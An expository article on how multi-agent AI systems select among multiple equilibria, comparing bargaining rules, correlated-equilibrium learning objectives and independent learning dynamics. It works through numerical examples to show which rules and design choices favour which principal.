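# How multi-agent AI systems select among equilibria, and who gains from the selection

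## Why there are several equilibria, and how to tell whom a selection favours

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents act in the same environment, and what each one achieves depends on what the others do. Two purchasing agents may haggle over a price, or two delivery vehicles may meet on a narrow road. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that deployed it. These interactions often have more than one stable outcome, or equilibrium, and these can divide the gains between the principals very differently. Equilibrium selection is the process or rule by which the agents reach one of them.

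*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists multiple equilibria among the possible causes of conflict between AI agents. A resource can be split in many ways, and agents that make incompatible demands may lose the share that any of those splits would have given them. However, Hammond and colleagues call it contentious to picture agents as selecting among equilibria, or to assume that one can always identify the right equilibrium. An agent that learned by trial and error may never have compared the alternatives.

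### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game is any situation in which one agent's result depends on what other agents do. A description of a game lists the agents, the actions available to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers that express how good each combination of actions is for each agent. A strategy is an agent's plan of action, which may involve chance. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

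*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the prisoner's dilemma these payoffs: two agents who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other agent gets 0. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But an equilibrium need not be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other feasible outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Here, mutual cooperation would make both agents better off.

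It also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2010) uses a small game in which two sides each name one of three contracts. If both name the same contract, it takes effect; otherwise, both get nothing. The two sides are called the "row agent" and the "column agent" because the usual payoff table puts one agent's choices in the rows and the other's in the columns.

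| Contract that both name | Row agent gets | Column agent gets | Total | Row agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 60 | 65 | 8% |
| 1 | 12 | 20 | 32 | 38% |
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 37 | 97% |

If the column agent names contract 0, the row agent gets 5 by naming 0 and nothing by naming anything else, so it names 0 even though that contract is poor for it. If the row agent names 0, the column agent also does best by naming 0. The same holds for contracts 1 and 2, since even at contract 2 the column agent prefers its payoff of 1 to nothing. Each contract is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Each is also Pareto-optimal as long as the agents must settle on a single contract, because switching from any contract to another makes one of them worse off.

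Perfect rationality does not help the agents choose. Each should name whichever contract the other is going to name. Even if both know all the payoffs, and know that the other knows them, they cannot work out from this which contract to name. Holding out for contract 2 is the right policy for the row agent if the column agent gives way, but otherwise it lowers the row agent's payoff.

The agents could also randomise, which adds four more equilibria. In one of them, both agents spread their choices over all three contracts in proportions that leave the other agent indifferent between them. They match only about 11% of the time, and their average payoffs are about 3.2 and 0.9, so each gets less than it would from agreeing on its least favourite contract.

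Both agents can do better than contract 1 by following a shared signal. In a correlated equilibrium, the signal draws a joint action from a distribution and recommends to each agent its part, and no agent gains by deviating if the others comply. Suppose a fair coin decides between contracts 0 and 2. Each agent expects the other to name the contract the coin picks, so it names that contract too. The average payoffs are 20.5 for the row agent and 30.5 for the column agent, more for both than under contract 1. But a coin weighted three to one towards contract 2 also produces an equilibrium, and it gives the row agent 28.25 and the column agent 15.75, so the agents' interests still conflict over how the coin is weighted.

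Signals can achieve still more if each agent sees only its own part of the signal. Garrido-Merchán's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one swerves, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. A device picks "both swerve" half the time and each of the two one-sided outcomes a quarter of the time, and tells each driver only what that driver should do. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and prefers 7 to 6. A driver told to swerve puts the chance that the other swerves at two thirds, and expects 4.67 whether it obeys or not. Neither gains by disobeying, and when both obey, their average total is 10.5, against at most 9.33 in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

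### Coordination and bargaining

When a game has several equilibria, whether the selection creates winners and losers depends on how far the agents' interests agree. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a coordination problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that require some coordinated action to reach. In a pure coordination problem, the agents have identical interests over those equilibria. In the paper's example, both agents receive a payoff of 1 if they match on either of two actions and nothing if they do not.

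Agents can fail badly at coordination even when their interests don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. The choice of rule hardly favours anyone in this case, since either would have served everyone if both models had followed it, and nobody gains from blocking an emergency vehicle.

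A bargaining problem, by contrast, is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences, although they share an interest in reaching some agreement. Stastny and colleagues separate symmetric from asymmetric cases. In a symmetric game, if a pair of payoffs is attainable, so is the same pair with the agents swapped. If one concert gives two agents 3 and 2 and another gives them 2 and 3, choosing by a fair coin flip gives each 2.5 on average and satisfies any impartial standard, meaning one that ignores which party is which. If the payoffs are instead (4, 1) and (2, 2), impartial standards can favour different concerts. The first has the larger total, but the second is better for the worse-off agent, so principals with different ideas of fairness may build agents that hold out for different concerts.

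The three-contract game is an asymmetric bargaining problem, since no contract offers (60, 5) to balance the (5, 60) of contract 0. Bargaining solutions, which are formal rules for picking a division, disagree even about this small game. But if the payoffs are in a common unit, no impartial standard that counts a gain to either party as an improvement can rank contract 2 above contract 0. Swapping the two parties' payoffs under contract 0 gives (60, 5), which is better for both than contract 2's (36, 1). Stastny and colleagues use a similar comparison to call some equilibria unreasonable. An unreasonable equilibrium is still an equilibrium, so two agents that have settled on contract 2 have no individual reason to leave it.

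### Why repetition adds more

Agents that meet repeatedly can make their actions depend on what happened earlier, which greatly enlarges the set of equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent can play grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other agent defects and then defecting forever. Whether this sustains cooperation depends on the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. Garrido-Merchán calculates that with a factor of 0.6, permanent cooperation is worth 7.5 to each agent and defection 6.5. With a factor of 0.4, cooperation is worth 5.0 and defection 5.67. Cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game when the factor is above one half, although it is not an equilibrium of a single round.

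The standard folk theorem gives the general result. If agents observe one another's actions, share a source of randomness and care enough about the future, practically every feasible pair of average payoffs is an equilibrium payoff, provided each agent gets more than the other could limit it to. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this includes both the even split (3, 3) and (4.3, 1.01). In the three-contract game, it includes any mixture of contracts and failed matches that gives the row agent an average of more than about 3.2 and the column agent more than about 0.94. For instance, the agents could alternate between contracts 0 and 2, or play contract 2 nine times in ten, using the threat of disruption to sustain either pattern.

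Garrido-Merchán concludes that people who train such systems learn almost nothing from finding that agents reached an equilibrium of a repeated game, and that the informative question is which one they reached.

### Two meanings of "favour"

A claim that selection favours the strong can mean two things. The reference point for both is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without an agreement. What a single party gets without an agreement is its outside option. The surplus is the total gain from agreement over the disagreement point.

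A selection favours a party if it gives that party more than half the surplus. In the three-contract game both outside options are zero, so contracts 0 and 1 favour the column agent and contract 2 favours the row agent. A selection favours an advantage if increasing that advantage alone raises its holder's share, even if the holder still gets less than half. For example, if an agent's share rises from 20% to 35% after its principal pays for a better model, the selection favours capability but still favours the other agent. A party may also get 90% because of an accident in the history of play rather than any advantage.

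The word "alone" matters because advantages tend to come together. A wealthy firm is likely to have a better model, more data and less need of any particular deal, and a comparison of wealthy firms with poor ones cannot show which of these did the work. The advantages to keep apart are:

- the outside option;
- capability, in the sense of skill at reasoning, planning and negotiating;
- information, for example about the other side's costs;
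- wealth;
- speed of learning, meaning how fast an agent adapts to the other's behaviour;
- the ability to commit, that is, to bind oneself credibly to a course of action;
- control of the rules under which the agents interact.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, sort advantages differently, by the availability, quality and quantity of the agents a user can deploy. Quality includes the underlying model's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. An agent can be better in one of these respects and worse in another, and an aggressive disposition may help in a negotiation but hurt in customer service. Several modest agents may also outperform one superior agent if they are diverse enough. Sharp and colleagues think agents could widen or narrow existing gaps, depending largely on who has access. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*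 (2026) cites early evidence that the less capable agent predictably loses in negotiations, but leaves open whether this inequality is more troubling than existing kinds.

Shares also have limits as a measure. They require a common unit, such as money. If the row agent's payoffs in the three-contract game were measured in a unit half the size, contract 1 would become (24, 20) and would seem to favour the row agent, although the contract was the same. A more capable agent may also enlarge the total, so that the other party's share can fall while its payoff rises.

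### The dispute over the benchmark

Measuring gains from the disagreement point seems natural, since no party would accept an agreement that left it worse off than no agreement. It also isolates what the agreement adds, but it takes as given whatever the parties already hold.

Suppose two parties can divide 100 between them, and that without a deal one would get 60 and the other nothing. The surplus from a deal is 40. Splitting it evenly gives each party 20 on top of its outside option, so they end up with 80 and 20. This selection favours neither party if gains are measured from the disagreement point (60 and 0), but it favours the first if they are measured from zero. With an outside option of zero, the first party would have got 50 under the same rule. A study of whether better outside options help a party therefore has to compare total payoffs, because each party's share of the surplus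 is one half in both cases.

A party can also shift the disagreement point by making threats. If the better-placed party can lower the other's payoff from refusing by 20, the surplus grows to 60, and an even split leaves them with 90 and 10. The rule still divides the surplus evenly, but the threat has moved 10 from the weaker party to the stronger one. Outside options can even change which equilibria exist. If the row agent in the three-contract game got 6 whenever the two sides failed to match, contract 0, which gives it 5, would no longer be an equilibrium.

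Some designers defend the benchmark on moral grounds. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats fairness in machine learning as a bargaining problem between groups of people, uses a baseline predictor's performance as the disagreement point, on the principle that cooperation should not harm participants. This principle offers less to a group that the baseline serves badly than to one it serves well, because any improvement is measured from that low level.

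Elsewhere the benchmark is plainly a design decision. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a bargaining experiment with language models as buyers and sellers, told the agents that failure to agree would yield zero. This put the two sides on an equal footing, which real buyers and sellers seldom have. In the scheme described in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), a third-party mediator runs the bargaining process and assigns each agent a penalty for disagreement. Whoever sets those penalties has some control over the division before the agents make any offers.

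Measuring from zero is not neutral either, because it attributes to the selection inequalities that existed before the agents met. It also assumes that the parties have an equal claim to the whole total, which a party that contributed most of it will dispute. The choice between measuring from zero and measuring from the disagreement point matters most for outside options and wealth, because the disagreement point already includes them. When a party gains by learning faster or committing earlier, and the total and the outside options stay the same, its share rises under both benchmarks.

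## Selection rules written into the algorithm

A designer can choose among equilibria in advance by writing a selection rule into the agents' software. The software computes or learns the feasible payoffs, and the rule picks one outcome from them. This works only if one designer controls all the agents or several designers have adopted the same rule, because agents that follow different rules may fail to agree. Most of these rules come from bargaining theory, and they differ in how much they give to a party that starts in a better position.

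### Four rules applied to three contracts

Let x₁ and x₂ be the payoffs of two parties, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs without an agreement. Let m₁ be the most party 1 could get without leaving party 2 below d₂, and define m₂ the same way for party 2.

| Rule | Outcome it picks |
|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of gains, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂), with neither party below its disagreement payoff |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The best outcome at which both get the same fraction of their largest possible gain: (x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) |
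| Egalitarian | The best outcome at which both gain equally: x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂ |
| Utilitarian | The largest sum, x₁ + x₂ |

The Nash and utilitarian rules each maximise a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome using all parties' payoffs. If the parties have only a few options, there may be no outcome at which they gain equally. The egalitarian rule then becomes maximin, which maximises the smaller of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can similarly maximise the smaller of the two fractions found by dividing each party's gain by the most it could gain.

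In the three-contract game, both disagreement payoffs are zero, and the best possible payoffs are 36 for the row agent and 60 for the column agent.

| Contract | Payoffs (row, column) | Product | Fractions of best payoff | Smaller payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 60 | 300 | 14%, 100% | 5 | 65 |
| 1 | 12, 20 | 240 | 33%, 33% | 12 | 32 |
| 2 | 36, 1 | 36 | 100%, 2% | 1 | 37 |

The Nash and utilitarian rules select contract 0, which gives the row agent 8% of the total, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky and maximin rules select contract 1, which gives that agent 38%. Naidu and colleagues designed the example so that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would select different contracts. They show that random errors can lead a population to either contract, depending on the kind of error.

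The Nash rule picks this lopsided contract because it maximizes the product of the two payoffs, so proportional changes matter. Moving from contract 0 to contract 1 multiplies the row agent's payoff by 2.4 but divides the column agent's by 3, which lowers the product. The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the payoffs, and it picks the same contract because the column agent can gain more from an agreement than the row agent can.

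### Lotteries over contracts

The results change if a shared signal, such as the weighted coin described earlier, determines whether the agents get contract 0 or contract 2. If the signal gives contract 2 with probability p, the row agent gets 5 + 31p on average and the column agent gets 60 − 59p. Contract 1 is no longer a candidate, because some of these lotteries give both agents a higher average payoff than it does.

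Each rule now determines p. The product (5 + 31p)(60 − 59p) is largest at p = 0.428. The two fractions, (5 + 31p)/36 and (60 − 59p)/60, are equal at p = 0.467, and the two payoffs are equal at p = 0.611. The sum is 65 − 28p, so the utilitarian rule keeps p at zero.

| Rule | Chance of contract 2 | Row agent | Column agent | Total | Row agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0% | 5 | 60 | 65 | 8% |
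| Nash | 43% | 18.3 | 34.8 | 53.0 | 34% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 47% | 19.5 | 32.5 | 51.9 | 38% |
| Egalitarian | 61% | 23.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 | 50% |

Lotteries more than triple what the row agent gets under the Nash rule. Without them, the least drastic way to give the row agent more is contract 1, under which the column agent loses 40 and the row agent gains 7. With a lottery, the column agent loses only 1.9 for each unit the row agent gains. Much of the inequality under the Nash rule therefore came from the short list of contracts rather than from the rule. However, the lottery figures are averages. In a single meeting the row agent gets either 5 or 36, so a lottery that is fair on average still leaves one side with very little.

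### What the axioms require

The Nash rule has a stronger justification than its formula suggests. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived it from a few general assumptions about what a reasonable solution should look like. In modern terms there are four of these axioms, and they apply to problems in which lotteries are available:

- Pareto optimality: the chosen outcome is Pareto-optimal.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
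- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's payoffs does not change the chosen outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the rule did not choose does not change the choice.

The three-contract game shows why these axioms allow only one outcome. Scale invariance permits dividing the row agent's payoffs by 18.26 and the column agent's by 34.76, so that the two payoffs from any lottery between contracts 0 and 2 sum to 2. If all non-negative pairs summing to at most 2 were feasible, the problem would be symmetric, and the first two axioms would require (1, 1). The actual problem has fewer options, but (1, 1) is still among them, so by independence it remains the choice. In the original units this is (18.26, 34.76), the outcome with the largest product of payoffs.

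Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to exactly one solution. Their set keeps the first three axioms above but replaces independence with monotonicity. Suppose the options change so that, for every payoff party 1 might get, the most that party 2 can get is at least as high as before. Monotonicity requires that party 2 not end up with less.

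Under the Nash rule, a party can end up worse off because one of its options improved. Suppose two parties can choose (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) or any lottery over these. The Nash rule picks (75, 75). If only the last option changes, from (100, 0) to (100, 70), the Nash rule switches to (100, 70), and party 2 loses 5. After the same change, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves from (75, 75) to about (76.9, 76.9), so both parties gain.

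The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the opposite weakness. It depends on each party's best option even if that option has no chance of selection. Without lotteries, it picks contract 1 of the three. If contract 2 is removed, the row agent's best payoff falls from 36 to 12. Contract 0 then gives the agents 42% and 100% of their best payoffs, while contract 1 gives them 100% and 33%, so the rule switches to contract 0. The row agent loses 7, even though contract 2 would not have been selected. Under this rule, a party that controls the list of options can gain by adding an extreme one.

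The egalitarian rule satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, since adding options never makes either party worse off. It also satisfies independence, but not scale invariance. The utilitarian rule is not scale invariant either, and it does not depend on the disagreement point.

### Outside options and risk aversion

Suppose parties A and B divide 100, and without a deal A would get 40 and B would get 10. The Nash rule maximises (x − 40)(90 − x), where x is A's amount. This splits the surplus of 50 equally, so A gets 65 and B gets 35. In general, A gets (100 + d₁ − d₂)/2, where d₁ and d₂ are the amounts A and B would get without a deal, so each extra unit of d₁ moves half a unit from B to A. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give the same division here. The utilitarian rule does not choose between divisions, since they all add up to 100.

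When the list of options is short, a small change in an outside option can matter much more. In the three-contract game without lotteries, the Nash rule still selects contract 0 when the row agent's outside option is 1, because 4 × 60 is more than 11 × 20. Raising the outside option to 2 moves the selection to contract 1, because 3 × 60 is less than 10 × 20, and increases the row agent's payoff from 5 to 12.

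Attitudes to risk also affect the division. Suppose neither party has an outside option, A's utility equals the amount of money it receives, and B's utility is the square root of the amount it receives. B is risk-averse, so it would accept 25 for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing, whereas A would want 50. The Nash rule gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives them 61.8 and 38.2. If B were risk-neutral, both rules would split the money evenly.

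The Nash rule gives B less because B's utility falls slowly as its amount shrinks. Moving from an even split to the Nash division raises A's utility by 33% but lowers B's by only 18%, so the product of their utilities rises. A person with B's preferences would therefore do better with an agent that bargains as if it were risk-neutral, which would get 50. These rules may also indirectly favour wealthier people, even when both outside options in the negotiation are zero, if people with little to fall back on are more averse to risk.

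### Why the units matter

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give the same answer whatever units each party's payoffs are in. Doubling one party's payoffs doubles every Nash product, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. It also leaves unchanged each party's fraction of its best payoff, which the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules compare one party's payoffs directly with another's, so they need a common unit.

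In the example with the risk-averse party, the two parties' utilities have no obvious common unit. The egalitarian rule gives B 90.5 of the 100 if its utility is the square root of its amount, and 38.2 if its utility is ten times the square root. Both functions describe the same preferences, since B would make the same choices between gambles under either.

This is a practical matter for designers who train agents on rewards, because a reward is just a number that the designer assigns to an outcome. Multiplying an agent's rewards by two does not change which actions are best for that agent when it acts alone. But in the three-contract game it changes what the agents should do together:

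- Under the utilitarian rule, the sums become 70, 44 and 73, so the choice moves from contract 0 to contract 2. In the original units, the row agent's payoff rises from 5 to 36.
- Under the egalitarian rule with lotteries, the chance of contract 2 falls from 61% to 41%, and the row agent's average falls from 23.9 to 17.8 in the original units.

A designer who inflates its own agent's rewards gains under the utilitarian rule and loses under the egalitarian rule. One remedy is to divide each agent's gains by its largest possible gain, which turns the egalitarian rule into the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The Nash rule doesn't need this correction if the software subtracts the disagreement payoffs before multiplying. If it multiplies raw rewards instead, adding a constant to one agent's rewards can change the result.

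### Objectives for learning agents

The calculations so far assume that the payoffs are known. Correlated Q-learning, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced in 2003, combines a selection rule with learning by trial and error. In ordinary Q-learning, a single agent estimates how much total reward each action will bring in each situation, counting later rewards at a discount. These estimates are its Q-values. In correlated Q-learning, each agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, a) for every situation s and every joint action a. After the agents take joint action a, receive rewards rᵢ and arrive in situation s′, the estimate changes as follows:

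Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

Here α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. Vᵢ(s′) is what agent i can expect from the new situation. To calculate it, the software treats the Q-values in s′ as the payoffs of a small game, finds a correlated equilibrium of that game, and takes agent i's average payoff in it. Since there are usually many correlated equilibria, the method needs an objective for choosing one. Greenwald and Hall proposed four:

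| Objective | What it maximises | Result in the three-contract game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of payoffs | Contract 0: (5, 60) |
| Egalitarian | The smallest payoff | Lottery: (23.9, 23.9) |
| Republican | The largest payoff | Contract 0: (5, 60) |
| Libertarian | Each agent's own payoff | Mismatch: (0, 0) |

The libertarian objective fails because each agent solves a different problem. The row agent names contract 2 because that equilibrium is best for it, and the column agent names contract 0 for the same reason. Their choices belong to different equilibria, so both get nothing.

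Ramsey and Szajowski, in *Correlated Equilibria in Competitive Staff Selection Problem*, avoid this by having both agents maximise the payoff of one named player, which gives that player its favourite equilibrium. They apply the four objectives to two departments that interview the same candidates one at a time. Suppose there are two candidates, their expertise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and failing to hire carries no penalty. The first candidate scores 0.4. If only one department makes an offer, it gets 0.4 and the other expects 0.5 from the remaining candidate. If both make an offer, chance decides who hires the candidate, and each expects 0.45. If both decline, they compete for the last candidate and expect 0.25 each.

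Each department would like the other to hire first, and using a fair coin to decide the order gives each 0.45 on average. The utilitarian objective does not require the coin, since the total is 0.9 whoever hires first. The republican objective requires that one department get 0.5 but does not specify which. Only two objectives settle the division: the egalitarian objective, which splits the total equally, and the one-player version of the libertarian objective, which favours the named player.

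None of the four objectives includes a disagreement point, and Ramsey and Szajowski note that the criteria do not come from Nash's bargaining problem. An agent's outside option therefore affects the selection only if it changes which outcomes are equilibria.

Learning also may not reach the intended equilibrium. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) reports that agents learned correlated equilibria in a standard set of test games. But it proves convergence only for certain variants of the method, and only in games where one agent's gain is the other's loss or where all agents have the same interests. The proofs therefore don't cover bargaining problems, in which the agents' interests conflict only in part.

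Agents can follow a utilitarian rule without knowing one another's payoffs. *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (Borowski, Marden and Shamma, 2015) presents an algorithm in which each agent observes only its own payoff and a random number that all agents see. An agent's strategy assigns an action to each range of that number. A content agent usually keeps its strategy, and a discontent one tries strategies at random. A discontent agent with average payoff u, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where ε is a small number.

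If two agents are discontent, the chance that both become content at once is ε^(2−u₁−u₂), which rises with the sum of their payoffs. The process therefore favours the largest total, although no agent calculates it. Borowski and colleagues show that the agents play the coarse correlated equilibrium with the largest sum most of the time. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by committing to a fixed action before it sees the signal.

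The units matter again because payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1. Dividing both agents' payoffs by 60 gives contract 0 a total of 1.08 and contract 2 a total of 0.62. Dividing each agent's payoffs by its own highest payoff gives totals of 1.14 and 1.02, so contract 0 still wins, but narrowly.

### Equal probabilities without equal payoffs

Maximising a sum can leave ties, as happened with the two departments. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule that always gives a single answer, the maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium. Among all correlated equilibria, the rule picks the one that maximises the Gini impurity, 1 − Σσ(a)², where σ(a) is the probability that the signal recommends joint action a. Gini impurity is largest when every joint action has the same probability. It is different from the Gini coefficient,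 which measures income inequality.

The rule also does not depend on the units in which each agent's payoffs are measured. It uses payoffs only to check that no agent gains by disobeying, and multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive number does not change the result. A designer therefore cannot shift the selection by scaling up an agent's rewards, which is possible when the rule maximises the sum of payoffs.

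But the rule equalises probabilities rather than payoffs. In the three-contract game, six of the nine joint actions are mismatches that give both agents nothing. The maximum-Gini equilibrium spreads probability over these as well, so the agents match only 48% of the time. The row agent averages about 8.6 and the column agent about 12.6. Both would be better off under contract 1, which gives them 12 and 20.

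Marris and colleagues note that spreading probability across outcomes can lower payoffs, so they offer stricter versions in which any agent that disobeys its recommended action must lose at least a set amount. In their example, two drivers at a junction each choose whether to go or wait. The strictest version has one driver go while the other waits, with each driver going half the time, as a traffic light would.

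The strictest version can favor one agent in an asymmetric game. In the three-contract game, it recommends contracts 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 16%, 6% and 78%, giving average payoffs of 29.6 to the row agent and 11.4 to the column agent. The column agent gets only 1 from contract 2, so the signal must recommend that contract often for the column agent's average loss from disobeying it to reach the required margin, which benefits the row agent. The margin is measured in payoff, so the result again depends on units unless the designer rescales the margin for each agent.

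Marris and colleagues designed the rule mainly for training, where it sets the mixture of existing strategies that a new strategy learns to respond to. Spreading probability is useful there because it prepares agents for many different partners. One of their test games is a negotiation between a smuggler and a sheriff who may accept bribes, and they judge success by the sum of the two payoffs rather than by how the players divide it.

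### Limits on each agent's regret

*Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) combines the utilitarian objective with a limit on regret, which is what an agent could have gained by playing a different action. During training, a neural network that sees all the agents predicts their regrets and future payoffs. The algorithm maximises the sum of payoffs while keeping the size of each agent's regret below 0.15. If an agent's regret exceeds this limit, the penalty on it grows until the agents change their behaviour. A further term keeps the agents exploring early in training.

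Lee and colleagues claim that these individual limits balance the agents' payoffs by ruling out outcomes where one agent yields and another benefits, since the yielding agent has high regret.

This argument is mistaken because regret measures how much an agent could gain by changing its action, not how low its payoff is. Contract 0 is an equilibrium, so the row agent has no regret there, although it gets only 5. Contract 0 also has the largest sum of payoffs, so the objective favours it. In the game of chicken that Lee and colleagues use, an agent can also have a low payoff and no regret. Each driver gets 3 if both yield, a lone yielder gets 1 while the other driver gets 4, and both get 0 if neither yields. In a single round, the lone yielder has no regret, because holding out would reduce its payoff to 0. When both yield, however, each could gain 1 by holding out. The limit on regret is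 therefore easier to meet at the lopsided outcomes than when both drivers yield.

Lee and colleagues report that their agents nevertheless learned balanced behaviour in chicken, while agents trained with other methods often drifted towards one-sided outcomes. The utilitarian part of the objective could explain this, because the players' payoffs total 6 when both yield and 5 when only one does.

The larger experiments compare the method with several established training methods, including MAPPO and MADDPG, over five runs each. In a simulated game of tag, the gap between agents' cumulative regrets was 54 with the method, compared with 2,192 for MAPPO and 2,322 for MADDPG. A small gap in regret is weak evidence of a small gap in payoffs, though Lee and colleagues treat it as evidence of fairness. The method's average reward was 13, compared with 228 for MAPPO. When Lee and colleagues removed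 the limits on regret, total regret rose from 482 to 510 and reward fell from 12.6 to 10.9. The rise in regret is about as large as the variation between runs, and the fall in reward is well within it. They did not report how the removal affected the regret gap, so the comparison cannot show that the limits narrowed it.

Harvest is a game in which apples grow back more slowly when agents pick too many. Researchers can measure inequality in its payoffs directly with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents collect the same amount.

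| Method | Total reward | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134 | 0.26 |
| MAPPO | 117 | 0.18 |
| QMIX | 94 | 0.40 |

Phi-Actor-Critic collected 15% more than MAPPO but divided it less equally. Lee and colleagues prefer Phi-Actor-Critic because it scored 99 to MAPPO's 95 on an index that multiplies the total by one minus the Gini coefficient. MAPPO's score had a standard deviation of 7.6, so this advantage is uncertain.

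## How independent learning settles on one equilibrium

Many multi-agent systems have no rule for selecting an equilibrium. Each agent learns by trial and error to increase its own reward, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. These independent learners can still settle on an equilibrium, and which one they reach depends on where they start, how fast each of them learns, and how often they explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. Designers usually choose these settings for technical reasons, but the settings can also change who gains.

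### Basins of attraction and the stag hunt

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at that equilibrium. If two agents have two actions each, a starting point is a pair of probabilities, one for each agent's first action, and the basins are regions of a square. Near the boundary between basins, a small change in the starting point can lead to a different equilibrium. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the term "equilibrium selection risk" for the danger that deploying a new policy moves a system into the basin of a worse equilibrium. The paper treats this as separate from the risk that the policy is misaligned.

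The stag hunt is the standard example. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Suppose each gets 5 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined two ways to compare such equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is at least as good for every agent as any other equilibrium, and better for at least one. In this game, that is the stag equilibrium. In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the agents' losses from deviating alone. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 2, and one who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 3. The products are 4 and 9, so hare is risk-dominant. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so more than 60%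 of the time. If two learners start by choosing each option half the time, their expected payoffs are 2.5 from stag and 3 from hare, so both drift towards hare.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) measured the basins in a stag hunt by starting learners from each point on a 21-by-21 grid. The learners used policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts an agent's action probabilities in the direction that raises its own expected reward. They reached the stag equilibrium from only 27% of the starting points.

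More training does not necessarily lead independent learners to the better equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán analyses a cooperative game with equilibria worth 4 and 3, in which independent learners that never stop exploring settle on the one worth 3 because it is more robust to a partner's mistakes. More samples, a larger network or a better learning rate would not change this outcome, but a deliberate bias in how the agents learn can. For example, a lenient agent disregards some of the low payoffs that its partner's exploration causes.

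The speed of learning can also change the size of a basin. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both agents can end up playing grim trigger and so cooperate. For a middle range of discount factors, the basin of this equilibrium covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points at any learning rate. If the discount factor is high enough and the agents explore little, learners that update their estimates gradually can have a larger cooperative basin than learners that replace the old estimate at every step.

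### The two-contract game

The hunters agree about which equilibrium is better. We can see what learning does when agents disagree by using only contracts 0 and 1 from the three-contract game.

| | Column agent names 0 | Column agent names 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent names 0 | 5, 60 | 0, 0 |
| Row agent names 1 | 0, 0 | 12, 20 |

Neither contract is payoff-dominant, because the row agent prefers contract 1 and the column agent prefers contract 0. Both contracts favour the column agent, but contract 0 favours it more.

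Suppose each agent meets many partners, nearly all of whom name contract 0. A row agent's expected payoff is 5 times the share of column agents who name 0 if it names 0, and 12 times the share who name 1 if it names 1. It therefore switches to contract 1 once more than 5/17 of column agents, about 29%, name 1 by mistake. Column agents have more to lose by switching, and do so only if more than 75% of row agents name 1 by mistake. If nearly everyone names contract 1 instead, column agents switch to contract 0 once more than 25% of row agents name 0 by mistake, while row agents switch only once more than about 71% of column agents do.

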